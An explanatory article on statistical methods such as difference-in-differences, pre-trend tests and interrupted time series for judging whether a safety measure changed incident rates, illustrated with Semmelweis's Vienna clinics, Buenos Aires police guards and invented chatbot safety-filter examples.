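# Comparing trends to judge whether a safety measure changed incident rates

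## What does it take to say that a safety measure changed an incident rate?

A safety measure is a rule, device or practice that someone introduces to make a harm less frequent, such as a speed limit, a hygiene rule in a hospital, or a filter on a chatbot's replies. Harm rises and falls for many reasons, so if it falls just after a measure is introduced, people will credit the measure even if something else caused the fall. Epidemiologists, economists and sociologists have developed a few kinds of comparison to separate the measure's effect from those other causes.

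They need a few terms. An *incident* is an event that caused harm, or could have, and that meets a stated definition. *Exposure* is the amount of activity in which incidents could occur, such as miles driven, births attended or conversations held. The *incident rate* is incidents divided by exposure, and bare counts can mislead badly without it. In 1846 the larger maternity clinic in Vienna lost 459 women, while a small clinic at Würzburg lost 27 in one year. But Vienna admitted 4,010 women and Würzburg 102, so a patient at Würzburg ran more than twice the risk. (For AI products the exposure figure is often missing.)

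The *treated group* is the set of places, products or users that received the measure. The *comparison group* is a set of similar ones that did not receive it in the period studied. The *counterfactual* is the incident rate the treated group would have had without the measure. The measure's effect is the treated group's actual rate minus the counterfactual, which nobody can observe because the group received the measure.

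Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He wrote Y_t(u) for the outcome of a unit u (such as a clinic or a state) with the treatment, and Y_c(u) for the outcome of the same unit without it. The effect on that unit is Y_t(u) − Y_c(u), but only one of the two outcomes ever occurs. Holland described two ways around the problem. A scientist can assume that the unit is stable and use its earlier, untreated outcome in place of the missing one. Or a statistician can estimate an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit, taking treated outcomes from some units and untreated outcomes from others. Both approaches usually rely on untestable assumptions.

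### Why there is seldom a trial

A randomised trial is the best substitute for the counterfactual. Chance decides who gets the measure, so the two groups otherwise differ only by luck, and in a large trial those differences are small. Safety measures are often introduced in a way that rules out such a trial. In 1955, 324 people died on Connecticut's roads, a record for the decade. Two days before Christmas, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that any driver convicted of a first speeding offence would lose their licence for thirty days. The rule covered the whole state at once, so no drivers in the state remained under the old rules for comparison. Becky Griffiths notes in the statistics magazine Significance that a public health measure may also cover an entire population and leave no control group.

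The timing of a safety measure can also distort the comparison, because high incident rates often prompt the measure. Campbell and Ross argued in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* that the high death toll of 1955 had plausibly caused the crackdown. They contrasted it with a tornado, whose effects a researcher can study knowing that the earlier figures didn't cause it. When high rates do prompt a measure, the places with the most incidents are the most likely to adopt it, and they adopt it when their rates are at their worst.

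### Two clinics in Vienna

The Vienna General Hospital of the 1840s is a good case because it had two maternity clinics that could be compared. By 1841, doctors and medical students trained in Clinic 1 and midwives trained in Clinic 2. The day and hour of a woman's arrival determined which clinic admitted her. Childbed fever, an infection that follows delivery, killed far more women in Clinic 1. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician there, came to suspect the autopsies, which the doctors and students performed but the midwives did not. In March 1847, a colleague died after a scalpel cut during an autopsy, and his body showed much the same damage as the bodies of the women who had died. In mid-May, Semmelweis made everyone in Clinic 1 wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

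Clinic 1 is therefore the treated group and Clinic 2 the comparison group. Admissions measure exposure. The incidents are deaths from any cause, which Semmelweis used as a proxy for deaths from childbed fever; in the one period that allows a check, the fever accounted for 92% of them. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* (Stang, Standl and Poole, 2022) corrects the discrepancies in his tables and sets out the possible comparisons in modern form. The table below gives deaths per 1,000 women admitted, from Semmelweis's yearly totals for 1841–1846 and the corrected figures for 1848, the only full calendar year in which he oversaw handwashing.

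| | 1841–1846 (no handwashing) | 1848 (handwashing in Clinic 1 only) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 (doctors) | 99.2 | 12.7 | −86.5 |
| Clinic 2 (midwives) | 38.8 | 13.4 | −25.4 |
| Clinic 1 minus Clinic 2 | +60.4 | −0.7 | −61.1 |

### Adopters against non-adopters

The simplest comparison is between groups with and without the measure at a single date. In 1848, there were 12.7 deaths per 1,000 in the clinic with handwashing and 13.4 in the clinic without it, and a reader with only those two numbers would conclude that handwashing did nothing. For 1847, Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, give 30.4 deaths per 1,000 in Clinic 1 from June to December, the first seven months of handwashing, and 9.7 in Clinic 2 for the whole year. Comparing only these levels would suggest that handwashing tripled the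 death rate.

In the table, Clinic 1 started with 60.4 more deaths per 1,000 than Clinic 2. Handwashing and whatever else changed in its favour lowered its rate by 61.1 relative to Clinic 2, so it ended 0.7 below Clinic 2's. A comparison of levels always gives this final difference, which is the old gap plus the effect. Where the worst-hit places adopt a measure first, the old gap is large and has the opposite sign to the effect, so a measure that works can look useless or harmful.

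Comparing levels does remove causes common to both groups on that date. Semmelweis used this reasoning when many physicians blamed childbed fever on atmospheric or cosmic influences, replying that those would have affected Clinic 2 just as much. But the comparison doesn't remove any of the standing differences between the groups.

Even if Vienna's admission rule had worked perfectly, it would have made only the patients alike. That would have allowed a fair test of one clinic against the other, but the rule did nothing to make the clinics themselves alike, and chance had no part in deciding which of them took up handwashing. Irvine Loudon, in a commentary for the James Lind Library, calls the arrangement a controlled trial "by accident rather than design", and Lynøe and colleagues call it almost randomised. Stang and colleagues are more doubtful that the women were alike, since healthy ones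 who knew Clinic 1's reputation timed their arrival to avoid it.

### One group, before and after

Comparing Clinic 1 with its own past removes standing differences, because the hospital, the kind of staff and the teaching duties are the same. The rate falls from 99.2 to 12.7. Pierre La Rochelle and Anne-Sophie Julien made this comparison with monthly data in the James Lind Library's *How dramatic were the effects of handwashing on maternal mortality*. They put the average monthly rate at 106.5 per 1,000 before handwashing and 19.8 after. After allowing for seasonal swings and for the way one month's rate carries over into the next, they estimated a reduction of 88.7.

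Anything else that changed over the same period is a rival explanation for a change in the incident rate. Campbell and Ross listed six kinds of rival explanation, using Connecticut as their example. Road deaths there fell from 324 to 284 in the year after the crackdown, and the governor announced that the programme had saved forty lives.

- Some other event may have intervened, such as a dry year with fewer accidents in rain and snow.
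- A slow drift, like the gradual improvement of roads and medical care, may already have been under way.
- Publicity about the first year's figures may have made drivers more careful by itself.
- The record-keeping may have changed. Recorded suicides in Prussia rose by 20% between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over the records from local police.
- The figures may simply be unstable. Connecticut's drop was less than half the size of the rise the year before.
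- Regression to the mean may be at work, the tendency for a more ordinary period to follow an unusually bad one.

Regression to the mean is the one to suspect first when a bad year has prompted the measure.

The Vienna data have a similar problem. Between November 1846 and March 1847, before anyone washed in chlorine, Clinic 1's death rate dropped to 49 per 1,000. In April it rose to 183. Semmelweis explained that another assistant, Breit, had replaced him over the winter and rarely went to autopsies, whereas he dissected most mornings after returning in March. This fits his theory well, but he offered the explanation after seeing the numbers. From June 1847 to February 1849 the rate was 20 per 1,000, which is nearly 90% below April's rate but about 60% below the winter's, so the size of the fall depends heavily on which months count as "before".

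Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, compared the rate for the first five months of 1847, 56 per 1,000 births, with the rate for the last seven, 30 per 1,000, and attributed the difference to natural variation. Lynøe and colleagues explain that the 56 was probably an error, because Semmelweis's table lists 912 births for February and about 300 for each of the other months. Changing 912 to 312 raises the rate to 78. Klein's objection to a before-and-after comparison was still fair, because the monthly rate had varied widely in earlier years.

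### The difference of two changes

Clinic 2 can answer part of it. The midwives had not taken up chlorine washing, and their clinic's rate fell too, by 25.4 per 1,000. Handwashing next door is an unlikely cause of that, so some of Clinic 1's improvement would probably have come anyway. Subtracting the comparison group's change from the treated group's change gives

(12.7 − 99.2) − (13.4 − 38.8) = −86.5 + 25.4 = −61.1.

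This is the difference-in-differences. It removes lasting differences between the groups, because each group is compared with its own past, and it removes changes that affected both groups equally. The London physician John Snow is credited with its first use, according to Coleman's *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow's 1854 South London 'Grand Experiment'*. In *Communication of cholera by Thames water*, Snow observed that districts with water from a company that had moved its intake upstream now had fewer cholera deaths than districts supplied by another company, "a difference which did not exist in 1849".

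Anything that changed in only one group can still distort the result. The calculation depends on the assumption of parallel trends, that without the measure both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount. In Vienna there are at least two reasons for caution. First, if Clinic 1's reputation recovered along with its death rate, healthier women may have stopped avoiding it, and part of the fall would then reflect the change in patients. Semmelweis did not record the women's health on admission, so nobody can check this. Second, before June 1847 Clinic 1 at times sent its sick women en masse to other wards, where their deaths were recorded separately, while Clinic 2 did so only sporadically. The "before" figure for Clinic 1 is therefore too low, and the true fall was larger. Stang and colleagues also asked whether hidden transfers could have produced the low rate of 1848. To bring it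 back to the level of 1846, another 360 women would have had to die elsewhere, eight times the 45 deaths on record, which they rightly call unrealistic.

Newborn death rates provide some independent support. They fell from 76 to 42 per 1,000 in Clinic 1 and from 38 to 32 per 1,000 in Clinic 2. Stang and colleagues estimated the difference-in-differences at −28 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval −39 to −19).

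The subtraction assumes that, without handwashing, Clinic 1's death rate would have fallen by the same *number* of deaths per 1,000 as Clinic 2's. Clinic 1's rate in 1848 would then have been 73.8 per 1,000, which gives an estimate of about 217 lives saved that year. If we instead assume that Clinic 1's rate would have fallen in the same *proportion* as Clinic 2's, by roughly two thirds, it would have reached about 34 per 1,000 without handwashing, and the estimate is about 76 lives. Handwashing looks effective under both assumptions, but the first estimate is nearly three times the second.

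Sometimes that choice determines the verdict. The Tow Center's *What Would Have Happened Anyway?* describes Project Exile, a programme of longer sentences for illegal gun possession in Richmond, Virginia. Gun homicides there fell in 1998 and 1999, and the programme won wide praise. They were also falling in most other American cities, by about the same percentage. Richmond's fall was bigger only in absolute terms, and the city had started with more homicides.

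### The difference of two slopes

If two groups' incident rates were already changing at different speeds before a safety measure, a difference-in-differences estimate counts that gap as part of the measure's effect. Comparing how much each group's trend changed avoids this. In an invented example, a treated city's rate was rising by 4 a year before the measure and by 1 a year after it, a change of −3. In the comparison city, the rise slowed from 2 a year to 1, a change of −1. The difference between these changes, −2 a year, is the estimated effect on the trend. This method removes steady differences between the groups in both level and trend, but not the effect of anything else that changed one group's trend at about the same time. It also needs enough observations before and after the measure to estimate each trend.

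Straight lines fitted to the yearly rates for 1841–1846 suggest that the trends in Vienna's two clinics were not quite parallel. Clinic 1's rate was falling by about 2.6 per 1,000 a year and Clinic 2's by about 6.9. If those trends had continued, Clinic 1's rate would have fallen less than Clinic 2's without the safety measure, and the estimate of −61.1 would understate the measure's effect. This is weak evidence, because each line is fitted to only six points and a severe epidemic in 1842 affects the slope of both.

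Comparing slopes before and after a measure can also miss a sudden drop entirely. Handwashing worked within weeks of its introduction in May 1847, so Griffiths fitted both a jump and a change of slope to Clinic 1's monthly figures, adjusting for the season. She estimated that handwashing cut the death rate by 77%, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 21% to 93%. Her model also had no comparison group, so it could not rule out the effects of other changes that spring.

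## How does difference-in-differences separate the measure's effect from everything else?

The Vienna estimate used the midwives' clinic to work out what would have happened in the doctors' clinic without handwashing. A short derivation shows when this substitution gives the right answer. In an invented example, a company runs two chat services and adds a safety filter to one of them. The treated service had 50 incidents per million sessions in the quarter before the filter and 40 in the quarter after. Over the same period, the comparison service's rate fell from 30 to 27.

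### From four averages to one effect

Let T stand for the treated service's average incident rate and C for the comparison service's. A number in parentheses marks Holland's two possible outcomes, 1 for the rate with the filter and 0 for the rate without it. The effect is then

T_after(1) − T_after(0).

Econometricians call this the average treatment effect on the treated, because it concerns only the group that received the measure. The company knows T_after(1), which is 40. It can't observe T_after(0), but it can write that rate as a starting point plus a change:

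T_after(0) = T_before(0) + (T_after(0) − T_before(0)).

Feng, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Difference-in-Differences for Health Policy and Practice*, list three assumptions that together fill in the right-hand side. Under parallel trends, the comparison service's change can replace the term in parentheses. Under no anticipation, the filter had no effect before its start date, so T_before(0) is simply the observed 50. And if there were no spillovers, meaning that the filter on one service did not affect the other, then 30 and 27 are both untreated rates. The counterfactual is therefore 50 + (27 − 30) = 47, and the effect is 40 − 47 = −7 incidents per million sessions. Subtracting one change from the other gives the same answer:

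(40 − 50) − (27 − 30) = −10 + 3 = −7.

Without parallel trends the subtraction still produces a number, but that number is the effect plus an error:

estimate = effect + (treated group's change without the measure − comparison group's change).

Suppose the company had also retrained the model behind the treated service that week, and the retraining alone would have cut its rate by 10. Then the filter did nothing, and the error accounts for the whole −7. The four observed rates would be the same as before, so the company couldn't tell the two situations apart from those rates alone. (As in Vienna, the choice between equal numbers and equal percentages matters too.)

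The no-anticipation assumption fails if people respond to the measure before it starts, which distorts the earlier rate. If the company announced the filter early and some abusive users left at once, the earlier rate might be 50 when it would otherwise have been 53. The true counterfactual is then 50 and the true effect is −10, but the estimate is only −7. Early news can also push the estimate the other way, if users raise the earlier rate by hurrying to do what the filter will soon block. Feng and colleagues suggest ending the "before" period at the point where people could first have expected the measure, though parallel trends must then hold over a longer period.

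The estimate is biased if the measure also affects the comparison group, which is called a spillover. Suppose the comparison service's rate would have fallen to 25, but users whom the filter drove away moved there and raised it to 27. The true effect on the treated service is then −5, and the estimate is −7 because it wrongly includes the increase of 2 on the comparison service as a benefit of the filter. Feng and colleagues give the example of a tax on soft drinks that shoppers avoid by crossing into the next jurisdiction. An analyst who expects this can leave the neighbouring jurisdictions out of the comparison group.

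### The same subtraction as a regression

Analysts usually obtain the figure from a regression:

rate = α + β × Treated + γ × After + δ × (Treated × After) + error.

"Treated" is 1 for the treated service and 0 for the other, and "After" is 1 for the later quarter and 0 for the earlier one. In the example, the comparison service's earlier rate, α, is 30. The constant gap between the services, β, is 20, and the change they share, γ, is −3. The difference-in-differences, δ, is −7, so the treated service's later rate is 30 + 20 − 3 − 7 = 40. With many places or products and many periods, analysts give each unit and each period its own constant in place of β and γ. The estimate still means the same thing if every treated unit starts on the same date, but analysts need other methods when the dates are staggered.

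The regression also gives a standard error, which analysts can easily underestimate. A million sessions on one service are not independent trials of the filter, because they share the same model, engineers and week's news. Feng and colleagues advise calculating the uncertainty at the level where the measure was assigned, such as the service, hospital or state. They reviewed 42 difference-in-differences papers published in three American medical journals between 2022 and 2024, and only 20 did this. Even this correction may fail when only one group received the measure.

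Adjusting for other characteristics is necessary less often than in a comparison of levels. If one service has older users, and age affects only the level of its incident rate, the subtraction already removes that difference. Characteristics that affect the trend still need attention, such as rural residence when rural and urban patients have different trends and the comparison group has more urban patients. A changing mix of people can also distort the estimate, as it may have done in Vienna. Adjusting for something the measure itself can alter is risky, because it may remove part of the effect.

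### What earlier periods can show

Earlier periods offer a partial check on parallel trends, because neither group had the measure then. If the company has a full year of figures from before the filter, it can compare the two groups' trends over that year.

| Quarter | Treated service | Comparison service | Gap | Gap relative to quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 33 | 21 | +1 |
| 2 | 52 | 33 | 19 | −1 |
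| 3 | 51 | 31 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 (last before the filter) | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 (filter in place) | 40 | 27 | 13 | −7 |

An event-study plot is a graph of the last column, with a confidence interval around each point. Every point is a small difference-in-differences of its own, which compares one quarter with quarter 4. The filter cannot have caused the points for quarters 1 to 3, so Feng and colleagues treat such points as placebo effects, which should be close to zero and have narrow intervals. (If the gap had been drifting steadily, a comparison of slopes would suit the data better.)

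The pattern after the start date also matters. Roth (2024) observes that researchers generally find these plots more convincing when there is a jump or kink near the treatment date, because a steady drift between the groups can't explain one. If the effect appears late, the analyst should explain why. One paper in the medical review, on nursing facilities that had admitted patients with Covid-19, argued that deaths should rise only after a delay because the infection takes time to spread and run its course.

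A longer run of earlier data gives a difference in trends more time to emerge, which is one reason given in a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog for preferring ten earlier periods to fewer. The extra years help only if the outcome had the same causes then as in the study period. For example, checking whether two regions followed similar trends before 2019 would add little to a study of Covid-19 cases.

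Similar earlier trends make it more believable that the groups respond alike to ordinary events, but the assumption is about the later period, and even a long record can't rule out a difference then. A new cause can begin on the same day as the measure, like the retraining in the example, and the earlier figures won't reflect it. The groups can also differ in how they respond to conditions that the record doesn't cover. Two regions might follow similar trends through several good years and then diverge in a recession because one of them depends more on construction.

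### Why passing a pre-trend test can mislead

Many researchers use the plot as a test and conclude that the trends were parallel if none of the earlier points differs significantly from zero. Two thirds of the 42 medical papers used a test of this kind, which starts by assuming no difference. In *Pre-test with Caution* (2022), Roth showed that such tests often miss differences large enough to matter, and that relying on them can make the final estimate worse.

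He found 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading economics journals and could use 12 of them. For each of the 12, he calculated how steep a steady drift between the groups would have to be for the usual test to detect it half the time. In the most extreme case, a drift of that size would bias the result by more than the paper's estimated effect, and a 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect only 24% of the time. Drifts steep enough for the test to detect 80% of the time often produced biases about as large as the published effects.

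Roth's simplest illustration has one period before the reference period and one after it. The estimates for these two periods are equally noisy, the measure has no effect, and the groups drift apart at a steady rate. The drift pushes the two estimates equally far from zero, in opposite directions. If the test detects the drift in the earlier estimate half the time, the later estimate will also look like a significant effect half the time, which is ten times the intended 5% error rate.

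The comparisons that pass the test are also unrepresentative. Suppose the true gap between two services shrinks by 3 every quarter, from 26 to 23 to 20, and the filter, which starts in the last of the three quarters, does nothing. With perfect data, the company would find a false effect of −3, but it would also see the earlier drift of −3 and doubt the result. If chance raises the recorded gap in the middle quarter from 23 to 25, the earlier change is only −1, which passes the test, and the later change is −5. The chance error that hides the drift also exaggerates the effect, which is regression to the mean again. For drifts that the test detected half the time, Roth found that passing it could add as much as 48% to the bias in the average effect, and 103% to the bias in the first period after treatment.

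All 12 papers had passed peer review, and Roth acknowledges that this may have favoured papers whose tests were weak. He also worked mainly with steady drifts. A journal that requires the test may still publish less biased work overall, if the test screens out enough bad comparisons. Clearly diverging earlier trends remain a good reason to abandon a comparison group, but passing the test deserves less weight than it usually gets.

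One remedy is for the company to decide beforehand that a drift of more than 2 per quarter would matter, and go ahead only if the data rule out a drift that large. Noisy data would then make the comparison less likely to pass, rather than more likely as in the usual test. Feng and colleagues recommend considering these "non-inferiority" tests and found that none of the 42 papers discussed one. Choosing whether to proceed based on any such test can still introduce the selection problem.

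### How wrong would the assumption have to be?

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, let the later trends differ and calculate how large the difference would have to be to overturn the conclusion, instead of using a pass-or-fail test. In the most widely used version of their method, the analyst assumes that the departure from parallel trends after the measure was at most M times the largest departure between neighbouring periods before it. Setting M to 0 restores the original assumption.

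In the company's table, the gap moved from 21 to 19, then to 20, and then stayed at 20. The largest shift is 2. The possible effects of the filter in quarter 5 are therefore:

| M | Largest departure allowed | Range for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −7 |
| 1 | 2 | −9 to −5 |
| 2 | 4 | −11 to −3 |
| 3.5 | 7 | −14 to 0 |

If something other than the filter caused the whole effect, it must have moved the gap three and a half times as far in one quarter as anything did in the year before. The company can then check whether it knows of an event that could have done this.

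Random error makes the result less secure. If the ordinary 95% confidence interval around −7 runs from −11 to −3, a departure of 3 brings zero into the interval, so the result breaks down at an M of roughly 1.5. Rambachan and Roth's own intervals also allow for uncertainty about the earlier shifts. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that these intervals tend to widen when the earlier difference in trends is uncertain, so an analyst gains nothing from noisy data.

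*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), which used data from Google and Reddit, provides a recent example of a fragile result. The estimated effect on daily comments stayed statistically significant only up to an M of 0.30, and the effect on the number of people commenting each day only up to 0.50. A departure from parallel trends about a third as large as one the groups had already shown would therefore make the first result compatible with no effect. The effect may still be real, but a reader would want strong outside reasons to expect nearly parallel trends.

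How well the result holds up also depends on which earlier shifts are used for comparison. The company's largest shift came early in the year, and the later ones were 1 and 0. If only the last two counted, the result would hold up to an M of 7 before allowing for random error. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) generalises the method so that analysts can weight the earlier periods differently, which makes such choices explicit. If the main worry is a steady drift, the analyst can instead project it forward and allow it to bend by a limited amount. For instance, if the gap had been shrinking by 2 a quarter all along, the central estimate would be −5, with a margin on either side.

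### Eighteen English hospitals

The Safer Patients Initiative was a large programme run by the Health Foundation, a British charity, to reduce avoidable harm in hospitals. It combined many changes to how staff worked. *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* (Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2011) is an independent evaluation of the programme's second phase. It compared nine participating hospitals with nine matched control hospitals before and after the programme.

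The evaluation measured each step by which the programme might affect patients. A survey covered staff attitudes. Reviewers read the case notes of surgical patients and of high-risk patients with respiratory illness to see what care they had received. Purchases of soap and similar supplies served as an indirect measure of hand hygiene. The outcomes included adverse events, deaths among high-risk medical patients, deaths in intensive care, hospital-acquired infections and patient satisfaction. Measuring the steps as well as the outcomes helps because a fall in infections is easier to credit to a programme if hand hygiene improved more in the hospitals that had it.

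A before-and-after study without controls would have found many improvements. According to the Health Foundation's *Safer Patients Initiative* (2011), a summary of the evaluation, staff became markedly better at measuring vital signs and scoring patients' risk, hospitals used far more handwashing material, and infections fell sharply. But the control hospitals improved in much the same way. On the staff survey, the groups' changes differed significantly on only one dimension, which favoured the controls. Benning and colleagues found little added benefit on the main safety outcomes.

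The first phase had led to a similar conclusion. Benning, Ghaleb and colleagues (2011) used the same combination of surveys, case notes and outcomes in *Large scale organisational intervention to improve patient safety in four UK hospitals*. According to a later review, *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care*, there were 18 control hospitals, and only 1 of 11 changes in the staff survey favoured the programme. One favourable result in eleven comparisons could easily be due to chance.

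The practices themselves may still have been useful. Many aspects of care were already good at the start, which left little room for improvement, and the control hospitals were clearly changing too. If they were adopting similar practices for their own reasons, the difference-in-differences estimate measures what the programme added to a health service that was already changing. That is the right figure for a charity deciding whether to pay for the programme again, but it doesn't show whether washing hands prevents infection. If some of the control hospitals had copied the programme, the estimate would also understate the programme's effect.

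### Police guards in Buenos Aires

In other cases a measure may harm the comparison group, which makes the estimate too large. On 18 July 1994 a van bomb killed 85 people at a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires, and the government responded by placing Jewish and Muslim institutions under 24-hour police guard. The guards were assigned according to where the institutions were, not where crime was rising, so the economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky used their placement to study the effect of police on crime. They compared monthly car thefts on 37 protected blocks with thefts on the other 839 blocks in three neighbourhoods, and in 2004 reported that the guards had prevented about 0.08 thefts per protected block per month.

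In *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, Donohue, Ho and Leahy re-examined the data and doubted that the unprotected blocks showed what would have happened on the protected blocks without guards. After the attack, thefts fell on protected blocks but rose on unprotected ones, and difference-in-differences counts both changes as deterrence. The guards may have caused part of the rise, since car thieves could move to nearby unprotected blocks. In the neighbourhood of Oncé, more than a third of about 200 officers moved to guard duty, which may have left other streets with fewer police. The government also banned parking outside the protected buildings, so there may have been fewer cars there to steal.

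The two sets of blocks were also in different places. More than half of the unprotected blocks were in Belgrano, which had 0.11 thefts per block before the attack. Many of the protected blocks were in Oncé, which had 0.04.

Donohue and colleagues therefore split the unprotected blocks into "near" ones, up to three blocks from a guarded building, and "far" ones. They then kept only blocks that exactly matched blocks in the other groups on neighbourhood, thefts in each earlier month, and whether they had a bank, petrol station or public institution. This left 21 protected, 218 near and 68 far blocks. Relative to the far blocks, monthly thefts per block changed by −0.014 on protected blocks, which is indistinguishable from zero, and rose by 0.061, plus or minus 0.04, on near blocks. That rise amounts to about 13 extra thefts a month across all 218 near blocks. On these figures, the guards moved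 crime to nearby blocks rather than preventing it.

The new analysis also has weaknesses. Of the 21 protected blocks that remained, 15 had no recorded car thefts between April and the attack. A guard can't lower a count of zero, so the matched sample is poorly suited to detecting deterrence. The largest group of identical blocks in Oncé had seven protected blocks and only three far ones. Donohue and colleagues concede that the data do not support firm conclusions, and that the far blocks may not be a convincing comparison group either. But they do show how much the answer depends on which blocks are used for comparison. The original result also depended heavily on Belgrano. Without that neighbourhood, the estimated reduction shrinks to about 0.05 and is no longer statistically significant.

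### The objection that nobody can test the assumption

Difference-in-differences rests on a claim about events that never happened, as does every comparison without random assignment, for the reason Holland gave. But an analyst can test the claim's predictions without observing those events. Donohue and colleagues ran the standard calculation on the Buenos Aires data for June and July alone, before the guards could have had any effect. They found a "deterrent effect" significant at the 10% level, which counts against the comparison group.

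Analysts can check whether the services' trends would have differed anyway by looking at outcomes that the measure should not affect. If the company's filter blocks only advice on self-harm, but complaints about billing fraud fell just as sharply on the treated service, something else was probably improving that service. A second comparison group can also help. Suppose incidents fell by 10 on the treated service, by 3 on one untreated service and by 6 on another, and there is good reason to think that the treated service's fall would have been between 3 and 6 without the measure. The effect then lies between −7 and −4, and the company doesn't have to assume that either untreated service is a perfect match.

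Feng and colleagues give most weight to reasons that researchers state before they look at the outcomes, such as evidence that both groups faced the same policies and shocks. The English hospitals meet this standard better than the Buenos Aires blocks, because the hospitals all belonged to one national health service, while the attack in Buenos Aires and the response to it changed policing and parking together. Sensitivity analysis can't replace such knowledge. A multiple of past shifts is a sensible limit if later disturbances are of the same kind, but it is a guess if they are of a new kind, and researchers can't calculate which has happened. Most of the 42 medical papers gave little contextual support for their assumptions, and none calculated bounds on the error if those assumptions failed.

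## When do averages hide an effect that trends reveal?

In the last example, the two chat services' incident rates followed nearly the same trend for a year before the filter. If one service's rate had already been rising or falling while the comparison service's rate stayed flat, comparing averages from before and after the filter could have made it look more or less effective than it was.

Two hypothetical services, A and B, both add a safety filter at the start of quarter 5. Their comparison service has 15 incidents per million sessions in all eight quarters.

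| Quarter | A's rate | A's earlier trend, continued | Difference | B's rate | B's earlier trend, continued | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | | 24 | | |
| 2 | 12 | | | 22 | | |
| 3 | 14 | | | 20 | | |
| 4 | 16 | | | 18 | | |
| 5 (filter in place) | 16 | 18 | −2 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 | 14 | 20 | −6 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 7 | 12 | 22 | −10 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 24 | −14 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

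A's average rate is 13 both before and after the filter, so the difference-in-differences is 0. But A's rate had been rising by 2 a quarter before the filter, and it fell by 2 a quarter afterward. If the rise had continued, the rate would have reached 24 by quarter 8. Compared with that projected rise, the filter's effect grows from −2 to −14 and averages −8.

B's rate had been falling by 2 a quarter all year before the filter was added, and it kept falling at the same pace afterward. Relative to that trend, the filter had no effect in any quarter. The averages make it look like a success because B's fell from 21 to 13, giving a difference-in-differences of −8.

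From quarter 5 onwards, the two services and their comparison service have identical records. The verdicts differ only because of where an analyst believes each rate was heading. The filter's average effect on A could be 0 only if A's rate would have dropped from 16 to an average of 13 without the filter, just as the filter arrived. Such a drop can happen, particularly if a single unusually high quarter prompted the filter (regression to the mean), but it is harder to believe after a steady climb.

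### Fitting a line that can jump and bend

An interrupted time series is a design that projects a group's earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened after the measure. Griffiths used one for the monthly figures from Vienna's Clinic 1. The usual tool is a segmented regression, which fits a straight line to the earlier data and lets it jump and bend when the measure starts. For the services above,

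rate in quarter t = β0 + β1 × t + β2 × After + β3 × (t − 5) × After + error,

where "After" is 0 up to quarter 4 and 1 from quarter 5.

The earlier line has a starting level of β0 and a slope of β1. The level change, β2, is the distance between the new line and the old one in the first quarter with the measure. The slope change, β3, is how much steeper or flatter the new line is. The effect in any later quarter is therefore

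β2 + β3 × (t − 5).

For A, β2 is −2 and β3 is −4, so the effect in quarter 7 is −2 − 8 = −10. For B, both are 0.

Neither β2 nor β3 alone is the effect. If a measure causes confusion at first and then starts to help, β2 might be +3 and β3 might be −2. The effects over the first four quarters are then +3, +1, −1 and −3, which average to zero even though the measure is lowering the incident rate by the third quarter. Reporting the effect at stated dates is safer than reporting the two coefficients and leaving readers to combine them.

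The coding of the last term also affects what β2 means. In the formula above, that term counts time from the start of the measure, as it does in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*. Many analysts multiply "After" by t instead. The fitted lines are the same, but β2 becomes the gap between them at quarter 0, long before the filter existed. For A it would be +18, and anyone who mistook it for the immediate effect would conclude that the filter had caused a sharp rise in incidents.

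This mistake is common. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* surveyed 153 studies of drug use, of which 60 stated their regression and interpreted its coefficients. Fifteen of those 60 misread the level change in this way. Even a widely used tutorial, by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, multiplies by elapsed time and describes β2 simply as the level change. (The tutorial's worked example has no slope-change term, so its result is unaffected.)

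That example concerns Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. Lopez Bernal and colleagues used 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, and their model allowed only for a level change. Earlier research had suggested that the acute risk from secondhand smoke disappears soon after exposure ends, so any effect was likely to be a sudden drop. Admissions fell by about 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 16% after adjusting for the seasons and extra variation in the counts.

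They advise choosing the shape of the expected effect (a jump, a bend or a delayed response) before looking at the outcome. An analyst who tries several shapes and keeps the one that fits best will sometimes mistake random variation for an effect. Neighbouring months also tend to have similar incident rates, so there are fewer independent observations than months, and the standard errors need to account for this.

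Linden (2015), in *Conducting interrupted time-series analysis for single- and multiple-group comparisons*, suggests a further check using a false start date. The analyst takes only the data from before the measure began, picks a date near the middle, and fits the same model. If the line jumps or bends there too, a jump at the real date is weaker evidence that the measure had an effect. The analyst still needs a comparison group to rule out another cause that began at the same time as the measure.

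### Adding the comparison group

The version with two groups gives each group its own line, jump and bend:

rate = β0 + β1 × t + β2 × After + β3 × (t − 5) × After
+ Treated × [β4 + β5 × t + β6 × After + β7 × (t − 5) × After] + error.

The first row describes the comparison group, and the terms in square brackets describe how the treated group differs from it. Before the measure, the groups differ by β4 in starting level and by β5 in slope. β6 is the treated group's extra jump relative to the comparison group, and β7 is its extra change in slope, which is the difference in trends. The estimated effect in quarter t is β6 + β7 × (t − 5).

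With a flat comparison service, this gives the same answers as before. Suppose instead that the comparison service's rate, after four quarters at 15, had gone 14, 13, 12, 11. Something was lowering incidents there without a filter, and the model assumes that the same thing was affecting A. The estimated effects on A shrink to −1, −4, −7 and −10. For B they become +1, +2, +3 and +4, so its filter now looks harmful, because B's rate did not start falling faster when the comparison service's rate began to drop. The filter may have done harm, or the comparison service may have only just adopted an improvement that B had all along.

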